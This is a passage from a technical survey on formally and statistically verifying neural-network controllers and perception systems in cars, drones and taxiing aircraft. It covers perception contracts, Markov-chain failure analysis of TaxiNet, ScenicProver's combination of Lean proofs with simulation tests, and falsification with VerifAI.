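Dividing the task also made training easier. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train single networks, with up to 256 neurons per layer, on a whole track, but none completed a lap safely. The divided controller needed only two driving networks, one for each angle of right turn. The team mirrored them for left turns and used the 90-degree network on straights.

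Even so, verification took a lot of computation. A real sensor of this kind sends out 1,081 laser rays, but the team used 21 because the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of rays. The calculated entry region was 8 cm wide, on a track 1.5 m wide, and allowed the car's direction to vary by less than half a degree. To limit the growth of approximation errors, the team split each kind of turn into 1,000 smaller problems, which took an average of 6 to 12 hours each. The four kinds of turn therefore took about 36,500 hours of computation, or 19 days on the team's 80-core machine if each problem used one core.

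The analysis within each segment is still monolithic, so retraining a controller means repeating the analysis for every segment where the car might use that controller, even by mistake. The advantage is that the team did not have to find a separate contract for the network. They say that finding one is essentially equivalent to finding a loop invariant, a condition that remains true after every step, and that this is difficult in general.

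### Who finds ψ, and what if no network meets it?

In both Vehicle case studies, people found ψ. Daggitt and colleagues (2024) say this usually requires deep expertise in the subject, whether that is vehicle motion or how the body absorbs drugs. ModelPlex automates the last step, but somebody still has to supply a safe envelope and the condition that makes the induction work. For the aircraft networks, Teuber and colleagues took both from earlier research on collision avoidance. Ivanov and colleagues automated more of the search. Their program simulated the car from many starting points and looked for the smallest box-shaped regions consistent with the results. If the simulations suggest the wrong regions, the later proof fails, so a bad guess wastes time but doesn't make the result unsafe.

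A contract can also be impossible to meet. In the crosswind example, the 1.25 m limit is what remains of the 3 m between the centre line and the edge of the road after subtracting the effects of wind and sensor error. If the sensor can be off by e metres, the limit is 2 − 3e metres. A better sensor, with an error of 0.1 m, would raise the limit to 1.7 m and make the contract easier to meet. With an error of 2/3 m or more, nothing would remain, and no network could meet the contract, however it was trained.

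More often, the contract can be met, but the trained network violates it. Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove that a control envelope prevents collisions with another car in a single lane, for any length of trip. They then trained a network to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. NCubeV took 3.6 hours to show that the network violated the contract. The violations included 538 examples that ended in a crash in the simulator's default environment, even though the envelope guarantees that a safe action was available. For an improved network, they found 4,852 such examples. These counts of counterexamples aren't crash rates, so they don't show which network was more dangerous.

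The team also found that the simulator did not match its written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's standard setting, "brake" lowered the car's target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate towards 15 m/s. The two networks above came from a different setting in which "brake" worked directly, but both still failed.

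A failed contract does not prove that the system is unsafe, because ψ is sufficient for safety but may not be necessary. The network may violate ψ only in situations that never occur, or by taking an action that the envelope excludes only as a precaution. Running the counterexamples in a simulator, as Prebet and colleagues did, helps to identify the ones that matter.

Engineers can retrain a network that fails verification. Ivanov and colleagues needed three or four attempts with different training rewards before their controller passed. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to applying their method more widely is the shortage of networks that are safe for all time.

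If retraining fails, the same formula can check each action while the car is running. When the network picks a forbidden action, the software can replace it with a safe one, such as braking, or choose the allowed action the network rates highest. The network then doesn't need to meet the contract, because the envelope and the backup action keep the car safe. This works only if a safe backup exists and the software has accurate information about the car's situation. The highway formula uses the positions and speeds of both cars, so if a camera network supplies them, an error in that network can cause the check to allow a dangerous action.

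## How can a perception network be given a contract?

The contracts in the previous section were inequalities about quantities such as distances and drug concentrations, but a perception network receives pixels. The methods below therefore treat the camera and the network as one component that takes the true state of the world as input and outputs an estimate of it. The contract can then limit the error in that estimate, as the 5 m limit does for the braking car.

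The same spot on a road looks different in sun, rain and shadow, so a perception network can give different estimates for the same true state. Its contract must therefore allow a set of estimates for each state, or give each estimate a probability given that state.

### Perception contracts

Let x be the true state, e the environment (such as the lighting and weather) and h(x, e) the resulting estimate. A perception contract M gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates for each state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

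- **Conformance:** h(x, e) is in M(x) for every state and environment under consideration.
- **Correctness:** the system meets its requirement as long as every estimate is in M(x), whichever permitted estimates it receives.

Correctness depends only on the controller and the physics, so engineers can prove it with conventional tools. Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

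*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) derives the permitted error from the controller. Its example is a simulated electric car that must stay within 2 m of the centre of its lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and other software uses them to calculate the car's distance from the centre and its angle to the lane.

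A simpler car, which only moves sideways, shows how the tolerable error depends on the controller. At each step the controller moves the car back by half of d̂, the estimate of the car's distance d from the centre, so the new distance is d − d̂/2. Suppose the car must never get further from the centre. At d = 1 m, any estimate from 0 to 4 m is safe, since 0 leaves the car where it is and 4 m moves it to 1 m on the other side. At d = 0.1 m, the safe range shrinks to between 0 and 0.4 m, so underestimating d by 11 cm violates the contract.

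If the car only has to stay within 2 m of the centre, the contract is much looser. At d = 0.1 m, it permits any estimate from −3.8 to 4.2 m.

Hsieh and colleagues used the stricter kind of requirement, in which a measure of the tracking error must not increase from one step to the next. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the possible states into regions, and run the network on simulated images from each region.
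2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the network's average estimate from the true value. This allows for a constant bias, such as always reading 20 cm too far left.
3. Find the smallest distance, anywhere in the region, between this average and an estimate that would make the controller violate the requirement. The contract permits every estimate closer to the average than that.
4. Put the contract in place of the network in the controller's C code, and check the result with CBMC, a model checker for C programs.
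5. Measure how many of the network's estimates on test images are within the contract.

The share was over 90% in some conditions when the regions were small, the range of environments was narrow and the measure of tracking error was suitable. The match was poor in other parts of the state space, and Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to the strict requirement. Maps of the results show engineers where the network is least reliable.

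### Finding the light in which an aircraft can land

Hsieh and colleagues chose the range of environments beforehand, whereas Li and colleagues used an algorithm to narrow it down. In Li and colleagues' main study, a simulated aircraft starts its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 m above the ground. A network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. Only the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun vary in the environment.

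The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample states and lighting conditions, and fit a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates, here at least 90%.
2. Compute a set containing every state that the aircraft can reach if all estimates are within the contract.
3. If this set stays inside the boxes, return the contract and the lighting conditions. If it is completely outside a box at some time, report a counterexample.
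4. Otherwise, split the set of starting states, remove the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and repeat.

For one set of starting positions, the algorithm found a contract after 12 rounds. It had removed much of the range of very dim and very bright ambient light, as well as some conditions with normal ambient light in which glare from the sun hid the points on the runway. It kept some dim conditions in which the sun provided enough extra light. Nobody had to anticipate the glare, but the sun's angle had to be included as a variable.

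In 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, the aircraft always stayed inside the boxes. Under the removed conditions, it left them in 8 out of 10 landings. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulations of it failed.

Li and colleagues also applied the method to a drone that flies through a series of gates, with fog and darkness as the variables. All 20 simulated flights in the conditions that the algorithm had kept succeeded, and 19 of the 20 flights outside those conditions failed.

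### Conformance is measured, not proved

Nobody has proved that these networks meet their contracts for every image. The landing contract contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates and the drone contract 72.4%, but the proofs of correctness assume 100%.

This difference matters even when conformance is high. The 30 successful landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 98.6% were within the contract. An average of about 14 estimates per landing were outside it, and the proof doesn't cover a landing with even one such estimate. In one of the 30 landings, the aircraft left the set of states that the algorithm had computed as reachable, though it stayed inside the boxes.

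Hsieh and colleagues argue that a full proof is unrealistic. Nobody knows exactly how a camera image depends on light, road surface and weather, so in their view it "does not make sense to prove anything mathematically" about the camera. They offer statistical evidence instead, and argue that a system can often tolerate an occasional wrong estimate because physical motion is smooth. But they warn against treating the share of conforming estimates as the probability that the system is safe, because real conditions may be distributed differently from the test conditions. Li and colleagues likewise limit their results to operating conditions with the same distribution as their samples.

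This is a reasonable answer to the demand for a complete proof, but the statistics don't establish what happens when an estimate is outside the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* provides some evidence. Its method works out which true states could have produced an estimate, then controls the car as if it were in the riskiest of them. In 45 simulated driving scenarios where perception errors had led to a safety violation, the method prevented the violation in 33. The paper suggests that estimates outside the contract may have caused the other 12.

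### The weakest condition that keeps an aircraft on a taxiway

Perception contracts use data from the network. Assumption generation starts without such data, treats the network as able to output anything, and derives what the rest of the system needs from it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle from a camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35° away from it.

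In the simplest model there are three positions and three headings, so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller responds to them as follows:

| Estimated position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

With perfect estimates, the modelled aircraft never fails. The researchers then let the network give any of the nine outputs at any time and compute the weakest assumption, a condition that excludes unsafe sequences of outputs and nothing else:

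1. Combine the models of the controller and the aircraft, and mark every state in which the aircraft has broken a limit.
2. Work backwards, also marking states from which failure follows whatever the network does.
3. Group the states that are possible after the same sequence of outputs. If a group contains a marked state, mark the whole group.
4. Remove everything marked. The remaining sequences of outputs form the assumption.

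The same analysis produces requirements for single images. If the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and heading right, only a left turn is safe. Three of the network's nine outputs make the controller turn left: "right, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". The network can therefore misjudge the position or the heading, as long as the controller still turns left. If the aircraft is on the right but heading straight, going straight is also safe, and six outputs are acceptable. Engineers can check such requirements on any image whose true position and heading they know. The team's industrial partner uses them to help decide what to demand of the network.

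The assumption about sequences has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft together. With 101 positions instead of three, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and took 82 seconds to compute. It stays small partly because the model has no wind or skidding, so the controller's commands determine exactly where the aircraft goes. The 7 states correspond to the 7 safe combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. A more realistic model would need a stricter assumption, and there might be no condition on the outputs alone that guarantees safety.

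TaxiNet doesn't reliably meet even the assumption for the simple model. When Păsăreanu and colleagues used the network's measured error rates, the probability of a violation approached 1 as the journey got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version. They consider it infeasible to construct a proof about the camera and network, and instead propose using the assumption to train and test networks and to monitor them in operation.

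### Replacing the network with its error rates

If a network will sometimes break its contract, engineers can still calculate how likely the system is to fail. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, do this for the same aircraft by replacing the camera and TaxiNet with measured error rates. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings. The results for heading were:

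| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These rates, a similar table for position, and the models of the controller and aircraft together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then computes the chance of failure within a given number of steps.

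The first two steps can be calculated by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. It wrongly turns right if TaxiNet reads the position correctly (probability 0.842) but reads the heading as left (0.304), which has a probability of 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. Rarer combinations of readings raise this to 0.266. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading right. It turns right again if TaxiNet reads the position as central (0.339) and the heading as left (0.107), which has a probability of 0.036, or 0.037 with rarer combinations. This second turn breaks the heading limit. The probability of both turns is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The corresponding failure to the left is far less likely, because TaxiNet rarely misreads a left heading.

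The size of the model depends on the number of possible outputs, not on the size of the network, so PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds even for 30 steps. When Păsăreanu and colleagues also accounted for uncertainty in the measured rates, the analysis couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours. The model also assigns zero probability to errors that never occurred in the data, such as TaxiNet reading a left heading as right, which happened in none of 2,101 cases but may only be rare.

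The calculation also assumes that the images are independent samples and that their distribution stays the same over time. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions and leave relaxing them to future research.

### When one misreading leads to another

As with the braking car's estimator, errors in successive images are unlikely to be independent. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system fails after two misreadings in a row, and each reading is wrong with a probability of 0.1. Within three steps, it fails if readings 1 and 2 are both wrong or readings 2 and 3 are both wrong. If errors are independent, the probability is:

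0.1² + 0.1² − 0.1³ = 0.019

The last term avoids counting the case of three misreadings twice.

Now suppose that after a misreading, the next reading is wrong with probability 0.5. The first reading, and any reading after a correct one, is still wrong with probability 0.1. Readings 1 and 2 are then both wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The other way to fail is a correct reading followed by two wrong ones, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045. The total is 0.095, five times the earlier figure.

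Part of this increase comes from more misreadings overall, since the second reading is now wrong with probability 0.14. To keep this at 0.1 for every reading, the probability of a misreading after a correct reading has to fall to about 0.056. The probability of failure is then 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.056 × 0.5 = 0.075, still about four times as high as with independent errors. A test on separate images would find an error rate of 10% whether or not the errors are independent, and a Markov chain built from that rate would give a failure probability of 0.019 either way.

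TaxiNet's 1% chance of failure in two steps depends on the same assumption. Each wrong turn requires a misreading, and the two images come from nearly the same place in the same light. The real probability could therefore be several times higher, but the published error rates don't show whether it is. A Markov chain can represent runs of errors if its state also records whether the last reading was wrong. Engineers would then have to measure error rates on sequences of images.

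### Separate error rates for bright and dark

Lighting is an obvious cause of such runs, because a dark taxiway usually stays dark for a while. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* therefore divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. The method builds a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition and treats 20 steps in one condition as a scenario.

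To combine scenarios, it summarises each one by the probability of failure and the probability of finishing in each safe state, for every starting state. In the paper's small example with two safe states, a system that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, finishes in state 1 with probability 0.6 and in state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, it fails with probability 0.1. If it starts in state 1 and goes through the scenario twice, the probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

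Engineers compute each summary once and can then combine them in any order. For TaxiNet, computing the summaries took 80 seconds, while analysing a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios in PRISM without dividing it up took 482 seconds.

The results below are for 40 steps. They are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and heading straight.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
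|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model uses one set of error rates for all the images, as if the light changed at random at every step. Its result is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and just over half the correct figure for a dark one.

Because engineers may not know the order of the scenarios in advance, the paper looks for a condition on the starting state that still holds at the end of every scenario, provided the system hasn't failed. If each scenario that starts in this condition has a failure probability of at most ε, the probability of failure over k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. In bright light, the method proves a per-scenario bound of ε = 0.01, so ten scenarios have at most a 9.6% chance of failure. For any mixture of bright and dark, the paper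 uses ε = 0.306, and the bound for ten scenarios is 97%, which is too high to be useful.

The paper also analyses a simulated racing car, using track segments as scenarios. The worst-case probability of failure was 0.069 for four right turns and 0.338 for four left turns, so a designer might allow the car only on clockwise tracks. The models are coarse, so the paper advises against taking the exact probabilities too seriously, but comparisons like this one can still be useful.

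Using separate scenarios for bright and dark conditions accounts only for runs of errors caused by lighting. Within each scenario, the model still assumes that errors at successive steps are independent. A worn stretch of centre line could cause several misreadings in a row in any light, and engineers would have to identify that cause before they could make a scenario for it.

### Checking the error rates in a new environment

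Error rates measured at one airport may be wrong at another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check for this:

1. Use the original data to calculate a range for each error rate, wide enough to contain the true rate with a chosen level of confidence.
2. Use a model checker to find the worst combination of rates within these ranges. This gives a minimum probability that the system is safe.
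3. Collect data in the new environment, and calculate the probability that its error rates are also within the ranges.

The resulting guarantee has two nested probabilities. For example, engineers might be 95% confident that the system is safe at least 99% of the time in the new environment.

One test used a simulated agent that had to reach a target despite noisy estimates of the target's position. In the original environment, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.58, although the agent succeeded in every trial. The confidence that the error rates were within their ranges was 0.65 to 0.78. The team then created ten new environments by adding a large constant error to the estimates. The agent's success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence fell to zero in all ten. The check therefore detects large changes, but the team left out smaller ones because it couldn't establish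 whether they fell outside the model.

These confidence figures are weaker than the guarantee requires. The method divides the space into 576 squares, and the guarantee holds only if the error rates in all of them are within their ranges. Peper and colleagues report the median confidence over the squares because a few squares with little data would otherwise dominate the result. Even if every square had a confidence of 0.78 and the squares were independent, the confidence that all 576 error rates are within their ranges would be practically zero. The median can warn engineers that conditions have changed, but it isn't the probability that the guarantee holds.

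A second test used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must build up speed to climb a hill. Here, a network estimated the car's position from images. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top was 0.9991 from two starting points, but at both the car was already close to the top and moving at or near its maximum speed.

The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the states. In one test with the agent, reducing the width of the squares from 1 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0.036 to 0.9998. But finer grids soon lead to state explosion. With 30 divisions for each of its six variables, the landing aircraft would have 729 million states. Li and colleagues could analyse that aircraft because perception contracts work with continuous sets of states instead of a grid, but their method doesn't calculate a probability of failure.

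## How can proofs, tests and assumptions be combined into one guarantee?

Suppose the braking car's perception network meets its contract in 97% of test runs, but the braking proof holds only if the network meets it every time. Engineers may also have proved that the controller's code is correct, and the brake supplier may promise a failure rate that nobody outside the company can check. To guarantee anything about the whole car, the engineers need rules for combining the test result, the proof and the supplier's promise.

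ScenicProver applies such rules. Vin and colleagues first described it in November 2025 and have since revised it. It calculates a lower bound on the probability that a run of the system meets its requirement, and records which evidence the bound depends on. The researchers know of no earlier framework that does this for systems with black-box components in complex environments.

### Describing the road, the parts and the contracts

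The model of the surroundings is a program in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, used Scenic to recreate a 2017 accident in Tempe, in which a human driver turning left hit a self-driving car after two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The program places the two cars along the centres of their lanes, adds a third car, shifted by up to half a metre, to block the view, and puts a fourth 5 to 8 m behind the third. Each time the program runs, it picks exact positions at random, and a simulator plays out what happens next. A Scenic program thus defines which situations occur and how often, so every probability that ScenicProver reports is relative to the program used.

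Engineers describe the system as a set of components, which may be readable code or black boxes. Each component declares its inputs from other components, its outputs to them, what it reads from the surroundings and how it acts on them. The component is restricted to this declared interface because ordinary Scenic code can read or change anything in the simulated world, which would make it hard to reason about one component separately.

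Contracts are formulas in temporal logic, and they can refer to anything in the simulation, including facts unavailable to the car's sensors. A perception contract can therefore require the estimated distance to always stay within 10 cm of the true distance, and the tool can check this without defining what a car looks like in pixels.

A run is a finite sequence of states, one per time step, so a contract is either true or false of each run. The probabilities are also per run. Vin and colleagues leave guarantees about runs of unlimited length to future research.

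### Three kinds of evidence

For each contract, ScenicProver needs a lower limit p on the probability that a run satisfies it, and a confidence c in that limit. A confidence of 99.9% means that if engineers repeated the whole procedure many times, the limit would be correct at least 99.9% of the time.

The first kind of evidence is simulation. If a system satisfies its contract with probability p, it passes n independent runs in a row with probability pⁿ. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the limit at 99.9% confidence is the value of p for which this probability is 0.001:

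p¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, so p = 0.9931

A system that fails more than about 0.69% of the time would have had less than a 0.1% chance of passing all 1,000 runs. When no run fails, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 6.9/n, where n is the number of runs, so reducing the limit to a tenth takes ten times as many runs. This method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, also works when some runs fail. ScenicProver fixes the number of runs or the time budget in advance, so nobody can stop testing when the results happen to look good.

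The second kind of evidence is a proof. ScenicProver translates a component and its contract into Lean and generates the theorem to be proved. The user supplies the proof, and Lean checks it. A valid proof gives p = 1 for every possible run. The translation covers only code without loops that uses arithmetic and a few functions such as minimum and rounding, so in practice a neural network's contract has to be tested or assumed.

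Finally, users can declare an assumption by entering p and c themselves. The figures might come from a manufacturer's specification or a track test, or they might stand in for evidence that the team hasn't collected yet.

### The price of adding up contracts

Suppose the perception system meets its contract in at least 98% of runs and the brakes meet theirs in at least 99%. At most 2% of runs break the first contract and at most 1% break the second, so at most 3% break either. In general, the composed contract holds with probability at least:

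p₁ + p₂ − 1

This rule holds whether or not the components fail independently, because it allows for the worst case, in which their failures never coincide. It therefore remains valid if low sun or a worn road marking affects several components at once.

The confidence in the result is c₁ × c₂, the probability that both limits are correct, assuming engineers gathered the two pieces of evidence independently. This assumption matters little for test results. Two limits at 99.9% confidence give 99.8001% if they are independent, and at least 99.8% however they are related.

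If ten components each have a lower probability bound of 0.999, the lower bound for the system is 10 × 0.999 − 9 = 0.99. If we have 99.9% confidence in each component's bound, we have about 99% confidence in the system's bound.

Splitting a system into components therefore doesn't by itself reduce the amount of testing. Showing that one component has a reliability of 0.999, at 99.9% confidence, takes 6,905 runs without a failure. Testing the whole system directly takes 459 failure-free runs to show a reliability of 0.99 at 99% confidence. Testing the components separately therefore takes 15 times as many runs, even if each run exercises all ten of them. The method saves effort only if engineers can prove or assume some of the contracts, or reuse evidence they already have.

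### A proof for clear weather and tests for the rest

A proof often covers only some conditions. ScenicProver's new operation, the weak merge, combines such a proof with tests of everything else. Given contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) for the same component, the merged contract assumes that A₁ or A₂ holds and guarantees that G₁ or G₂ holds. If the first contract holds with probability at least p₁ when A₁ is true, and the second with probability at least p₂ when A₁ is false, the merged contract holds with probability at least:

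p₁ × P(A₁) + p₂ × (1 − P(A₁))

If a proof covers 40% of runs and tests give a lower bound of 0.95 on the probability that the guarantee holds in the rest, the lower bound for all runs is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.97. The ordinary merge keeps both guarantees. If they hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Merging the contracts loses nothing if G₁ and G₂ are the same. If they differ, the merged contract keeps only the weaker guarantee. For example, if one contract guarantees an error of at most 3 m in clear weather and the other at most 8 m in rain, the merged contract guarantees only at most 8 m in either.

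Engineers rarely know P(A₁) exactly, so ScenicProver samples scenes from the Scenic program and checks whether the proof covers each one. If it does, the tool records a pass without running the simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the scene and checks the second contract. This saves time only if the starting scene is enough to show whether the proof applies, as it is for conditions such as the weather or the width of the car ahead.

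### A braking car and a drone

In the first case study, a car must always stay more than 5 m behind the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar is assumed to guarantee an error of at most 10 cm if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser sensor is assumed to guarantee the same maximum error if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guaranteed maximum error.

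When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 10 cm of the truth, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. If the true distance is 30 m and the readings are 29.95, 30.08 and 50 m, the median is 30.08 m. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. The proof holds for any camera network, so this is a useful way to design around a learned component. But the proof covered only 35% of the scenes, so they tested the perception system in the rest.

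They also proved that the car's safety filter brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short. They assumed that the speedometer is exact and that full braking slows the car as expected in at least 99% of runs. Another Lean proof connects these contracts to the 5 m requirement. Pacti could not do this step automatically because it involves nonlinear arithmetic with rounding.

After eight hours, the lower bound for the perception system reached 95.59%. Combining this with the brakes' 99% gives 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59% for the whole system. Without the weak merge, the perception bound reached only 92.55%, which gives 91.55% for the whole system. The combined method passed that figure in 15 minutes.

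The second study simulates a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor, and keep approaching each while it is far away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The study assumes that both sensors have an error of at most 0.3 m when reception is good and the wind is light, and that the drone's motion differs from its commands by no more than a set limit. An AI tool wrote Lean proofs for the controllers and the filter that combines the sensor readings. Together, the proofs and assumptions cover 53% of scenes.

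| | Braking car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes covered by proof | 35% | 53% |
| Tests only: failures / runs | 220 / 3,594 | 0 / 1,752 |
| Proof and tests: failures / simulated runs | 197 / 3,643 | 0 / 1,738 |
| Proof and tests: runs counted in total | 5,519 | 3,718 |
| Lower limit from tests only | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Lower limit from proof and tests | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

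The drone never failed in either set of simulations, so the upper bound on its failure probability fell from 0.39% to 0.19% only because the tool counted 1,980 scenes as passes without simulating them. When there are no failures, a proof that covers a given share of scenes lowers the bound by about the same share. To reduce the bound to a tenth of its original value, the proof would have to cover 90% of scenes.

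### What the gain rests on

Both proofs assume sensor guarantees, and for the braking car that assumption appears to be false even in the simulation. The perception system failed in 197 of 3,643 runs (5.4%) outside the covered conditions. If it never failed within the covered conditions, a test across all conditions should have produced about 130 failures in 3,594 runs, but it produced 220.

The two analyses also contradict each other. The tests across all conditions put the perception system's true success rate between 92.55% and about 95.2%, but the combined analysis gives a lower limit of 95.59% for the same contract and the same Scenic program. The most likely explanation is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes exceeds its 10 cm limit in conditions where it is assumed not to. A valid combination rule can give a wrong result if one of its inputs is false, so the contradiction doesn't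 mean the rules are wrong. The 99.8% confidence level doesn't account for this kind of error, because it is calculated as if the declared assumptions were true.

The 91.55% baseline for the car combines a test of the perception system with the same assumptions and proofs about the other parts. It is therefore also not a test of the whole system, although Vin and colleagues describe it as monolithic testing. A run counts as a failure if the distance estimate is ever off by more than 10 cm, even if the car stops with plenty of room. Testing the 5 m requirement directly might have given a much better result, since 3,594 runs without a violation would give a limit of 99.8%. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems* describes the underlying problem, which is that contracts can ensure safety when components meet them but cannot quantify safety when components don't. The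 drone comparison is fairer because its baseline tests the whole drone.

Neither study includes a trained network. The car's camera reading is the true distance plus a small random error, and the drone's position estimates are its true position plus errors typical of each sensor. ScenicProver can run a real network as a black box, but these results don't show how well the method works with one. The limits also apply only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future research.

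A new controller can still invalidate the old test results for perception, because ScenicProver's combination rules require all test results to come from the same distribution of runs, and that distribution depends on the whole system. Proofs don't have this problem, because they hold for every run.

ScenicProver does make it easy to find what its final figure depends on, because it prints an assurance case, a structured argument that traces the figure back to each proof, test and assumption. The run counts that show the problem with the car's sensors come from such a printout.

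### Searching for failures

ScenicProver builds on an older approach that searches for failures without trying to bound their probability. VerifAI, the toolkit in which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues used Scenic, runs a simulator repeatedly, scores how close each run comes to breaking the requirement, and can use the scores to choose what to try next.

In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down car behind some traffic cones. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. When the broken-down car was orange, the neural network missed the cones, and the moving car changed lanes too late and crashed. In another test, a neural controller that balances a pole on a cart failed in 38 of 1,000 runs.

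Engineers can add the failures that a search finds to the training data. But a search aimed at failures covers dangerous situations more often than they occur in operation, so the share of failed runs is not the system's failure rate. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that the system is safe.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, use the division into components to narrow the search. Their braking system has a radar with a range of 30 m and relies on an image classifier for anything further away. The system starts at up to 40 mph (18 m/s) and up to 60 m from a stationary car. The classifier's input is a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels, and there are far too many possible pictures to search. The method has five steps:

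1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances that are safe.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the cases that are safe in step 1 but unsafe in step 2. In this "region of uncertainty", safety depends on the classifier.
4. Generate pictures for this region by varying the other car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness, and find pictures that the real classifier gets wrong.
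5. Simulate the whole system with those pictures.

The classifier AlexNet missed a car in the middle of the road in dim light, and the vehicle using it, which started 45 m away at 27 mph, crashed into the car. When the researchers moved the car to one side, AlexNet recognised it and the vehicle stopped in time. Other mistakes were harmless. For example, a second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 m away, but the braking system uses only the radar at that distance. Testing the classifier by itself would not have shown which errors were dangerous.

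Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division could support a proof if a verifier handled the two extreme versions and something else covered the region of uncertainty. One obstacle is that a real classifier can be right about one image and wrong about the next, so a system that is safe with both extremes could still fail when the classifier switches between them.

### Dividing the journey

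Long simulations take a lot of computation, and many journeys share the same stretches of road. *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the journey into segments instead of dividing the car into components. In its example, one simulated car follows another along a straight road to an intersection, where the leader turns left, turns right or goes straight on with equal probability. The follower must always stay 5 to 15 m behind.

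They simulate the first stretch until the distribution of the cars' final positions settles down. They then start each of the three continuations from positions drawn from that distribution. The follower met the requirement in all runs of the first stretch, and in 91%, 90% and 88% of runs of the continuations. The estimate for the whole journey is:

1.00 × (0.91 + 0.90 + 0.88) / 3 = 0.90

Simulating whole journeys gave 0.88 and took 3.85 times as many simulator steps. The divided results also show where failures are more common. In a second study, the follower succeeded in 63% of runs past a wall that blocked half the road, compared with 94% past oil barrels.

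The method works only for Markovian (memoryless) requirements, which can be judged at each instant without knowing what came before. Keeping a safe distance is one example, but "nearly stop at most once" doesn't qualify because a near-stop on one stretch of road affects what the car may do on the next.

Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, remove this restriction for requirements that a finite run can settle. They carry forward the state of a small monitor, which records, for example, how many near-stops have occurred. They simulate straights, curves, intersections and roundabouts separately, before anyone has chosen a route. They then estimate the result for a route by giving more weight to runs whose starting speed and position are likely at the end of the previous stretch.

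This method simulated the four kinds of road in parallel, for 15 minutes each. It produced 14.6 times as many runs as 15 minutes of simulating whole routes, and its estimates were on average slightly closer to their long-run values (off by 0.029 compared with 0.039). When both methods had the same total computing time, they were practically tied, but simulating the kinds of road separately still has the advantage that one set of runs can be reused for many routes.

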